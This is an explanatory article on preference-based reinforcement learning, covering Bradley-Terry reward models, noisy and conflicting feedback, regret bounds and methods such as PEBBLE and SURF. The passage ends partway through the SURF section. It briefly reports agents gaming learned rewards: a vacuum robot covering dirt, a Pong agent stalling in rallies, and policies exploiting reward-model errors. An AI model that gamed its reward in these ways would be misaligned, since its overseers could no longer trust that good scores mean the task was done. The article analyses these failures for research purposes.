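# Preference-based reinforcement learning from trajectory rankings: noise, conflicting feedback and slow adaptation

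## How an agent learns from comparisons of its behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, when nobody has written down a numerical score for good behaviour. A teacher looks at two short pieces of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, a computer can fit a function that predicts them, and the agent then practises until it scores well on that function. OpenAI has used a closely related method to train language models on people's choices between written answers.

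The vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. At each moment the agent is in some *state* (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an *action* (a set of forces on those joints). Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. In the ordinary setting, the environment gives the agent a number, the *reward*, after each action. The sum of the rewards is the *return*, and training adjusts the policy to make the return as high as possible.

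A designer has to write that reward, which is harder than it looks. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt, and so may learn to cover the dirt up. A reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and designers struggle to balance the two. If a task has several aims, the designer must also decide how much each is worth relative to the others. Some outcomes should never happen, but standard algorithms break down on an infinite penalty, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a model of medical treatment in which the penalty for the patient's death was 60 points.

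The teacher, who may be a person, a program or another AI model, sees two *segments*, short pieces of trajectory that often last a second or two, and judges which is better instead of scoring each one. This answer is called a *comparison* or *label*. People seem to be better at comparing than at scoring. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which relative judgements were easier to make than absolute ones and varied less, partly because people did not have to rely on a remembered scale that drifted over time. However, a comparison carries little information. A segment of a second and a half may contain 60 actions, and the label does not show which of them made it better or worse.

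### Rankings and pairs

A teacher can also rank several trajectories at once. A ranking of K items gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each item is paired with K−1 others and multiplying K by K−1 counts every pair twice. For example, ranking four trajectories in the order A, B, C, D gives six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had an AI model rank images of a simulated robot arm, and got three, six and ten pairs from rankings of three, four and five images.

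The six pairs from a ranking of four items give less information than six separate answers. If the teacher puts A above B and B above C, A over C follows without a separate judgement. One mistake can also affect several pairs. A teacher who wrongly ranks A last instead of first gets three of the six pairs wrong. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses each item in at most one pair, which makes the pairs independent under a standard statistical model of rankings. Four items then yield two pairs instead of six.

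A ranking also hides inconsistency, because even a careless teacher cannot produce a ranking that contains a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose instead that the teacher compares each pair of three segments separately, that the segments deserve returns of 3, 2 and 1, and that the teacher makes as much random error as the formula in the next part assumes. About 13% of the time, the answers will form a cycle, which shows that at least one of them is wrong.

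OpenAI ran into this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, which produced up to 36 pairs per request. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer could appear in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single training item and averaging the loss over them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the averaging also stops a request with nine ranked answers from outweighing a request with four.

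In statistics, splitting a ranking into pairs is called rank-breaking. It is fairly safe when the teacher has ranked everything. Khetan and Oh (2016) warn in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that giving every pair equal weight can produce estimates that stay wrong however much data is collected if the rankings are partial, for example when the teacher names only the third-best item. The alternative is to fit a model to the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model, which Katkuri and colleagues used, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the teacher picks the best of all the items, then the best of the rest, and so on.

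Some researchers instead build a ranking from pairwise answers. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a program inserts each new segment into a sorted list by binary search, then uses the list to derive a preference for every pair, which yields many pairs from few answers. But one wrong answer early in the search puts the segment in the wrong half of the list, and its pairs with all the segments between its correct position and its actual one are then wrong too.

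### The training loop

In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before trying again. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small simulated tasks. In the same year, Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework that allows for trajectories nobody can compare. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) replaced whole trajectories with short snippets from a common starting state, though only a program answered the queries. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) then estimated a reward from comparisons without needing a model of how the environment responds to actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human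 Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the best-known version of the idea, mostly added scale. It used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and clips of one or two seconds, and its agents learned several simulated robot tasks from about 700 human answers each.

Their loop has become the standard one, and Katkuri and colleagues still followed it in 2026 with an AI model as the teacher. It runs like this:

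1. The agent acts in its environment under the current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts segments out of these trajectories and chooses pairs of them to show.
3. The teacher watches each pair as two short clips and answers: left, right, tie or can't tell.
4. The program fits a *reward model*, a neural network that gives a number to each state and action, so that the numbers explain the answers collected so far.
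5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with the reward model's numbers in place of a hand-written reward.
6. The agent acts under the new policy, which produces new segments to ask about.

These steps run in parallel, so the agent keeps learning while the teacher compares clips. The policy is random at first, and the clips show mostly aimless movement. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on 500 early comparisons before the agent started learning, so that the agent would not settle into bad behaviour while the reward model was still close to random.

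The agent needs new comparisons as it learns because a reward model is only reliable on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. When the same researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

The program records each comparison as the two segments plus a pair of weights, which is (1, 0) if the teacher preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the teacher preferred the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. A tie trains the reward model to predict similar returns for the two segments. The program discards "can't tell" answers. The instructions to contractors illustrate the difference with a task in which a pendulum should point upwards. Two fallen pendulums are a tie, while a pendulum that has swung off the screen is usually a "can't tell". The reward model therefore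 learns nothing from the comparisons that people found too confusing to judge, and its training data slightly understate how often the teacher was unsure.

### From answers to a reward

To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that turns returns into predicted answers. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of the reward model's numbers over the two segments. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first is

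$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The predicted preference between two segments depends only on the difference between their returns. If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the prediction unchanged, so the program can shift the rewards to an average of zero before the policy trains on them. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

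The program then adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For one comparison with weights μ₁ and μ₂ the loss is

$$L = -\mu_1 \log P - \mu_2 \log (1-P)$$

and the total is the sum over all comparisons. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the answer that actually came.

If two segments have returns of 3 and 2, the gap is 1 and P = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the teacher prefers the first segment and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the teacher prefers the second. The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. When the teacher prefers the first segment, the slope has a magnitude of 0.27, and the update widens the gap by raising the rewards along the first segment and lowering them along the second. A preference for the second segment narrows the gap, and the slope is nearly three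 times as steep, at 0.73. A tie also narrows the gap, with a slope of magnitude 0.23.

Over many answers on the same pair, these pushes cancel out when the first segment wins 73% of the time. The difference in return that the reward model learns therefore depends on how often people disagree about the pair. If one segment won every time, its learned return would, in principle, be infinitely far above the other's.

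Christiano and colleagues fit an ensemble of reward models, normally three, each trained on a random resample of the comparisons. They then put the models' outputs on a common scale and average them. Because of the resampling, the outputs agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce.

The program uses this to choose which pairs to show the teacher. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, has each of the three models predict the answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models give the first segment chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair goes to the teacher. If all three give 0.5, the program skips the pair because the predictions are the same. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation of how much information an answer would provide, and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.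 One possible reason is that the predictions can differ on two clips that look the same to a person. Wilson and colleagues had guarded against this in "query by disagreement", which looks for policies that behave clearly differently from the same starting point. They reasoned that near-identical trajectories are hard to judge and make mistakes more likely.

### Allowing for careless answers

The Bradley-Terry model allows for errors, but makes them likely only when the two segments have similar total rewards. When the totals differ by 10, the chance of a contradicting answer is about 1 in 22,000. But people also look away or press the wrong arrow key on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. A random answer is equally likely to pick either segment, so a predicted probability P becomes 0.9P + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%.

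The effect is large where the reward model is confident. At a gap of 10, a contradicting answer costs about 10 without the assumption and about 3 with it. The force of the correction changes even more, as a little calculus on the two formulas shows:

| Gap in returns | Loss from a contradicting answer, plain formula | Loss with 10% random answers | Force of correction, plain formula | Force with 10% random answers |
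|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

Under the plain formula, a mistaken answer on an obvious pair changes the reward model more than any other kind of answer. With the 10% assumption, the same mistake has almost no effect. This protects the reward model from a tired teacher's mistakes, but if the model has become very confident of something false, the answers that could correct it also have almost no effect, at least on the pairs where the error is greatest.

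The assumption that errors are equally likely on every pair is also a guess, and nobody fitted the 10% figure to the contractors' actual mistakes.

### Wrong answers, conflicting answers and delay

On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of answers from an error-free program. Christiano and colleagues offered several possible explanations, including human error and inconsistency between contractors working on the same run. It helps to distinguish these two problems from each other and from the time the loop takes to respond when the goal changes.

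An answer is wrong when it contradicts what the teacher really wants. If 20% of answers are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the better segment of a pair still wins four times out of five, so the reward model gets the order right and only underestimates the gap. More answers help, but much less when errors cluster on certain kinds of segments, because the same mistake then recurs each time someone compares them. The set-up of the task can cause such clusters. Segments in the 2017 loop almost never start from the same state, and Wirth and colleagues point out that a preference between trajectories with different starts may reflect the starting situation rather than the behaviour. The contractors were told to ignore how the agent got into its situation, but that instruction is hard to follow.

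Teachers can give conflicting answers without making mistakes. If one wants the robot to run fast and another wants it to stay upright, no single reward can satisfy both. For the earlier pair of segments, with returns of 3 and 2, suppose 73 of 100 answers favour the first segment and 27 favour the second. These answers might come from one teacher who finds the choice fairly hard, or from 73 people who are certain of one thing and 27 who are certain of the opposite. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the segments and the choices, not on who made them. The fitted gap is therefore 1 in both cases, and another thousand answers in the same proportion would not change it. Telling the two cases apart requires extra information, which is why some later reward models include a term for each teacher.

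A reward model can be slow to adapt even when the teacher's answers are accurate. Suppose the teacher changes their mind halfway through training and answers perfectly from then on. The old comparisons are still in the data and contradict the new ones, just as they would if two people disagreed. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons. They did this to keep up with the agent's changing behaviour, but it also roughly determines how quickly the reward model can adapt to a new goal. Once 3,000 comparisons are stored, 1,500 new answers have to arrive before they equal the old ones in number. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so this would take between 75 minutes and a little over two hours of steady work.

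In practice it would take longer, because the teacher gets questions less and less often. In the robot tasks, the rate of questions had halved after two million time steps and fallen to a tenth after 18 million. Once the reward model reflects the new preference, the policy still has to learn the new behaviour, and an agent that has settled into one way of moving may rarely try anything else. Without some variety, the teacher never sees a clip of what they now want, so they cannot choose it. The researchers added a bonus for varied actions in the robot tasks partly for this reason.

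## What mathematics says about the number of comparisons needed

Suppose a teacher judges the same pair of segments n times, the better segment wins each answer with probability p, and the answers are independent. If the program goes with the majority, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent events, limits the chance that it picks the worse segment:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong majority}) \le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

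The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, p − ½, so a pair with half the margin needs four times as many answers. For the earlier pair of segments, with returns of 3 and 2, p is about 0.731. Bringing the limit down to 5% therefore requires n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.231²), or about 28 answers.

Now suppose a random error also flips each answer with probability e. The better segment wins if the teacher prefers it and no flip occurs, or if the teacher prefers the other one and a flip does occur. Its chance of winning is therefore p(1−e) + (1−p)e, and subtracting ½ gives

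$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Flipping shrinks the margin by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the number of answers needed grows by 1/(1−2e)².

| Share of answers flipped | Chance that the better segment wins | Growth in answers needed | Answers needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.731 | 1 | 28 |
| 5% | 0.708 | 1.23 | 35 |
| 10% | 0.685 | 1.56 | 44 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 2.78 | 78 |
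| 30% | 0.592 | 6.25 | 175 |
| 40% | 0.546 | 25 | 701 |
| 45% | 0.523 | 100 | 2,806 |

Moderate noise requires few extra comparisons, but heavy noise can make the majority answer useless. The 5% row matches the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, since a random answer agrees with the intended one half the time. At 50% flips the answers contain no information, and above 50% the majority converges on the wrong segment. Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the number of answers needed. An exact calculation gives 11 without flips and about 35 with 20% flips, though the ratio between these is similar to the ratio under Hoeffding's inequality.

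A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information. There are 100! ways to order 100 segments, and log₂(100!) is about 525, so no method can be sure of finding the full order from fewer than 525 answers, even perfect ones. Noisy answers carry less. If both segments are equally likely to be the better one, an answer that is right 73% of the time gives 0.16 bits, and randomly flipping 20% of such answers reduces this to 0.06 bits.

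### What comparisons leave undetermined

Some facts about the reward remain unknown no matter how many comparisons people answer. One is the constant that can be added to every reward without changing the program's predictions for segments of equal length. This constant doesn't matter when all episodes have the same length, but it does when the agent can affect the length. Suppose a robot earns 5 for reaching a goal, either directly in 10 steps or by wandering for 100. Both routes return 5. Adding 0.1 per step makes wandering return 15 and the direct route 6, while subtracting 0.1 per step makes them return −5 and 4. Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot distinguish these three rewards, so the designer has to choose the constant some other way. Shifting the average reward to zero is only a convention.

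One way around the problem is to state guarantees in terms of the probability that one trajectory is preferred to another, which the constant does not affect, rather than in terms of the reward itself. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*.

The scale of the reward is undetermined too, unless the designer assumes something about the noise. Put a steadiness parameter β into the Bradley-Terry formula:

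$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a careful teacher who sees a gap of 1 and a careless one who sees a gap of 2 can give the same answers. The usual formula sets β to 1, so the fitted rewards are in units of the teacher's noise.

Random flips shrink large gaps on this scale proportionally more than small ones. Suppose 20% of answers are flipped and the program fits the plain formula to a very large number of them. A segment that returns 1 more than some baseline wins 63.9% of comparisons with it, so the fitted gap is ln(0.639/0.361), or 0.57. A segment that returns 5 more wins 79.6% of the time instead of 99.3%, so its fitted gap is 1.36. The segments are still ranked correctly, but the second gap is only 2.4 times the first instead of 5 times.

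This distortion can change which policy looks best. A policy that gains 5 with a probability of 30%, and otherwise nothing, averages 1.5, so it is better than one that always gains 1. Under the fitted rewards, however, the first policy averages 0.41 and the second 0.57, so the agent would learn the worse one. A formula that allows for flips at the correct rate removes the distortion, which is a good reason to include the correction for careless answers and to estimate its rate from data.

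Comparisons may leave more of the reward undetermined than a constant and a scale. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the reward behind a set of answers is generally not unique, and cites work by Skalse and colleagues (2023) on the ambiguity that trajectory comparisons leave. It also cites Knox and colleagues (2024), who found that the reward is easier to identify if teachers judge a segment by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, instead of by its sum of rewards.

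### How quickly regret can fall

An answer about one pair of segments also affects a reward model's predictions for similar pairs, so the model does not have to sort every segment. Most theorems capture this by assuming that d known numbers, called features, describe each trajectory. For a walking robot, these might be the distance covered, the energy used and the number of falls. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the program has to learn the d weights.

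Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, analyse a program that runs two policies in each of T rounds and asks the teacher which of the two resulting trajectories is better. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the features and weights have known limits on their size. *Regret* is the running total of how far the average score of the two policies falls short of the best policy's score. A program that never improved would have regret proportional to T.

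In each round, their program discards every policy that another policy clearly beats under the current estimate of the weights. From the rest it picks the two whose expected features differ most in ways that earlier comparisons covered least. If the program already knows how the environment responds to actions, then with high probability

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \tilde{O}\left(\kappa\, d\sqrt{T}\right)$$

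The tilde means that the bound omits logarithmic factors, κ is a constant that depends on the range of scores, and the limits on features and weights are left out here. The average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If the program must also learn how the environment works, the bound gains terms that increase with the numbers of states and actions, but these terms also grow with T only as √T.

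The dependence on d and T is close to the best possible. Pacchiano and colleagues cite a known result that regret of order d√T is unavoidable in *linear bandits*, which are decision problems with a single step. But their method is hard to use because it has to search over pairs of policies, and even small problems have an enormous number of policies.

### Why lopsided pairs are expensive

The constant κ is the largest value of the reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope. At a gap of x, the reciprocal is 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ, which is 4 at a gap of 0, about 150 at a gap of 5 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10.

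If two segments differ greatly in quality, comparing them shows which is better but almost nothing about how much better. At a gap of 10, the worse segment wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 11, about once in 60,000. The program can tell these gaps apart only by how often the worse segment wins, so it needs a very large number of comparisons.

Until recently, every known bound on the number of fresh comparisons needed to train a language model under the Bradley-Terry model grew exponentially with the range of rewards, R_max. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They argue that part of the problem is comparing each new answer with one from a fixed, weak model. Almost any new answer wins such a comparison, so the wins do not show which new answers are best.

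Their method, SE-POPO, trains in about R_max stages and replaces the opponent after each one with the policy that the stage produced. Even a weak opponent is enough for a fixed amount of improvement, and after enough stages the opponent is good enough for the comparisons to be close. If the chance of winning is a linear function of d features, the method finds a policy within ε of the best using about

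$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right)$$

comparisons, leaving out a factor that depends on the number of candidate rewards.

The new bound still grows steeply, with the seventh power of the reward range R_max. The older arguments multiply the error by about e^R_max, which multiplies the number of comparisons needed by the square of that factor. Ignoring constants, a range of 5 gives a factor of 22,000 under the old bounds and 78,000 under the new one. At a range of 10, the factors are 485 million and 10 million. The new bound is therefore lower only when some answers are far better than others. In tests on a language model with 8 billion parameters, a simplified version of SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% and 72.4% for two earlier methods.

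Christiano and colleagues' loop already provides some of this benefit, because both segments come from the agent's own behaviour and are often similar in quality.

### Why the best-fitting reward can give a bad policy

Many programs learn from a fixed set of comparisons and cannot collect more. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that in this case the usual fitting method recovers the reward but can still produce a bad policy.

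They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with true weights θ*, and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Let θ̂ be the weights that fit n comparisons best. If the compared pairs vary in every feature direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

Here C is a constant and γ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic curve; γ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. The subscript Σ means that an error in any direction is weighted by how much the compared pairs differed in that direction. The bound can therefore be small even if the weights are badly wrong for features that hardly varied in the data.

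A policy trained on the fitted reward tends to exploit these errors. If an action appears in only one comparison and happens to win it, its best-fitting reward is as high as the limits allow, so a policy that picks the action with the highest reward will pick it. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which the policy based on the best-fitting reward is, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best policy, however many comparisons are used.

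Their remedy is pessimism, in which the program finds the weights that are plausible given the data, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. On the same four-action problem, this policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the guarantee depends on how well the data cover the behaviour of the best policy, which they measure by a number Λ that is large when coverage is poor. They also prove that in the worst case no method can get the shortfall below a constant times Λ√(d/n).

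This calculation cannot be done exactly for neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues regard the penalty that OpenAI used to keep a language model close to its starting point as a rough substitute. Pessimism only keeps the agent from relying on reward estimates that lack evidence. It probably would not have taught the Pong agent that played endless rallies how to win points, because the early comparisons contained too few examples of winning them.

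The same paper shows that if complete rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, fitting the whole ranking and splitting it into pairs both lead to the correct weights as data accumulate. Fitting the whole ranking has lower variance with large samples, so splitting loses some information.

### Choosing pairs without an impossible search

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces the search over pairs of policies with random draws of the reward weights. The algorithm fits the weights, then draws a random set around the estimate, with more spread in directions where data are scarce. It trains a policy on the resulting reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. Some draws will overestimate the reward for unfamiliar behaviour, which leads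 the agent to try it.

With high probability the regret is at most of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. A version judged only on its final policy needs about κd³/ε² rounds to get within ε of the best policy. Compared with the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, the randomness increases the regret by a factor of √d but makes the computation feasible. The theorem assumes that the reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward, which real algorithms often fail to do.

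A second version gathers trajectories in batches and chooses which pairs to show the teacher by *experimental design*, a branch of statistics for choosing informative measurements. The program computes the difference in features for each pair, then repeatedly adds the pair that most increases the determinant of a matrix summarising the differences covered so far. This favours pairs that differ in new directions over near-copies of earlier pairs. The teacher can answer a whole batch at once, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T.

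The regret bound stays the same apart from a constant factor. Sekhari and colleagues (2023) proved that regret of order √T requires a number of answers proportional to T in the worst case, so the worst-case number of answers cannot fall much either. But on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with experimental design matched or beat the others with far fewer answers. The teacher was a program that answered from the task reward, so the test does not show whether people would find the chosen pairs harder to judge.

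### Teachers who are unsure or mistaken

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher's competence with two numbers. The first is the steadiness β from the formula above. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β always picks the segment that looks better to them. The second, λ, describes how well the teacher knows the goal. The teacher judges by weights that differ from the true ones by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1/λ.

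One algorithm starts from N stored comparisons and then collects K new ones. In each round it draws two plausible combinations of environment and reward, computes the best policy for each, and has the teacher compare the results. It is judged only on its final policy, by how far that policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, this shortfall is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as N grows. In simulations on two small tasks, the final policy was better when there were more stored comparisons or when the teacher was more consistent or better informed.

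Unsteady answers average out, but a mistaken idea of the goal does not, because the teacher applies it every time. The proof by Agnihotri and colleagues counts an answer as an error when it contradicts the teacher's own scoring of the two trajectories. A steady teacher with the wrong goal therefore makes few errors by this definition, and collecting more answers from that teacher alone could not reveal the mistake.

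Shi and colleagues put a number on the cost of such systematic errors. In each of K rounds, M teachers compare the same two trajectories. For each teacher, add up over all rounds how far the chance of a given answer departs from that of an ideal teacher, and let ω be an upper limit on the total. In the worst case, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{K/M},\ \omega\right\}$$

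The algorithm of Shi and colleagues keeps regret to about √(K/M) + ω, where K is the number of rounds and M the number of teachers, by giving less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about. More teachers reduce the first term but not the second. With 10,000 rounds, going from 4 teachers to 100 lowers the first term from 50 to 10. If each teacher is off by one percentage point on average, ω is 100 however many teachers there are. A program that treats biased answers as unbiased can do much worse, with regret of order ω√K, which in this example equals the number of rounds.

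If the average departure stays above zero however long training lasts, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero under the worst possible arrangement of errors. Uniform random flips also change the answer probabilities in every round, but the better segment is still more likely to be chosen, and a program that knows the flip rate can correct for it.

### When the link between reward and answers is unknown

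Most of these results assume a known *link function*, the curve that turns a gap in returns into a chance of winning. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, mostly for convenience. Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO* (2026), assume only that the curve is smooth, rises with the gap, treats the two sides symmetrically, and has a value of ½ and a positive slope at a gap of zero.

Their method has no reward model. It works directly on the parameters of the policy network:

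1. The program makes a small random change to all the parameters.
2. It runs the old and the changed policy and collects N pairs of batches, with D trajectories from each policy in every pair.
3. The teacher says which batch in each pair is better on average.
4. If the changed policy wins the majority, the program moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction.

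Because the program uses only the winner and not the size of the win, it never has to convert answers into rewards. After T steps, for a network with m parameters, the expected steepness of the remaining slope in the policy's value is at most of order

$$\sqrt{m}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ′(0) is the slope of the link function at zero, which is larger for teachers who are better at close calls. Random flips at rate e turn one permitted link function into another and multiply this slope by 1 − 2e. To keep the middle term the same, N has to grow by 1/(1−2e)², the same factor as for a single pair, and the program does not need to know e.

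The last term arises because the policy that wins more comparisons is not always the one with the higher average return. Suppose one policy always returns 1 and another returns 10 in 30% of runs and 0 in the rest. The second has three times the average return, but a precise teacher who sees one run of each prefers the first policy 70% of the time. Larger batches reduce this problem because ε_D shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, but people would find it hard to judge the average quality of a large batch.

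The guarantee is also weaker than the earlier ones, because it shows only that the method approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve. There may be a much better policy elsewhere. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many comparisons per step, and the factor √m is large for neural networks.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, with one pair of trajectories per update and a program as the teacher. They compared it with ZPG, a similar method that assumes a logistic link, and with a standard reward model. All the policies started by imitating expert behaviour. The table gives the average final return.

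| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic answers | HalfCheetah, linear answers | Hopper, logistic answers | Hopper, linear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the wrong link function, ZPG lost 8% of its return on one robot and 22% on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost 3% or less. The reward model failed even with the correct link function, so something else caused the failure, perhaps the small amount of data. These results suggest that a wrong link function does moderate harm and that other weaknesses can do far more.

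### How far the theorems carry over to practice

An upper bound covers the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions, so it is a poor guide to how many comparisons a typical one needs. With 10 features, a largest possible gap of 5 and a target error of 0.1, the bound of κd³/ε² rounds gives 15 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their simulated robots with about 700. The theorems are more useful for showing how the number of comparisons scales with noise, accuracy and the range of rewards, and for setting lower limits that no algorithm can beat under the same assumptions.

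Those robots also had neural reward models, which most of the theorems do not cover. When Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to nonlinear reward functions, it gained a term that does not vanish as data accumulate. They left open whether a better proof could remove that term. They did show that with unlimited data the true reward function is among those with the lowest loss, but this does not guarantee that training on limited data will find it.

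The assumption of independence is a more basic problem, because even the calculation for a single pair depends on it. Suppose a teacher misreads 20% of pairs and gives the same wrong answer to them every time. The overall error rate is the same as with 20% random flips, but the majority answer on those pairs stays wrong however often the question is repeated. Weaker dependence also makes repetition less useful. If any two answers about a pair have a correlation of 0.05, then 78 answers are worth only about 16 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 20.

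## Experiments with error-free simulated teachers: how few comparisons are enough

Most experiments on reducing the number of comparisons replace the human teacher with a program. Researchers take a benchmark task that already has a hand-written reward and hide this task reward from the agent. The program adds up the hidden reward over each of two segments and always picks the segment with the higher total. No person has to answer, so researchers can repeat each training run five or ten times, and they can use the hidden reward to score the final behaviour exactly. To compare methods, they give each one the same number of comparisons, such as 1,000, and check how close its agent comes to the performance of an agent trained directly on the task reward.

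Most of the results come from two collections of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite includes walking and running tasks for bodies such as the two-legged Walker, the Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window, pressing a button or sweeping a puck into a hole.

### Exploring first and reusing old experience

To avoid spending early comparisons on aimless movement, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the agent explore before the first question. For 10,000 steps, it earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

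$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state to the current state s among all those visited so far, so the reward is high when the agent is far from states it has already visited. This phase needs no answers from the teacher, and by the end the agent has a varied set of clips to show them.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour because these cope better with a changing reward, but such algorithms need a lot of fresh experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step and trains on it many times. The stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them all after each update.

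On Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the task reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than its own counterpart trained on the task reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. When Lee and colleagues added the two changes one at a time on Quadruped, rescoring improved the results considerably and early exploration improved them further.

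The arm tasks took far more feedback, with budgets ranging from 2,500 comparisons for tasks like opening a window to 50,000 for the hardest. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate 50,000 comparisons would take a person between 42 and 69 hours.

### Getting more out of each answer

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways to learn more from a small set of answers. In the first, the reward model labels extra pairs that the teacher has not compared. It predicts which segment the teacher would prefer and keeps the prediction as a label if its probability is at least 99% (99.9% on some tasks). By the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 99% requires a gap of at least 4.6 between the segments' predicted returns.

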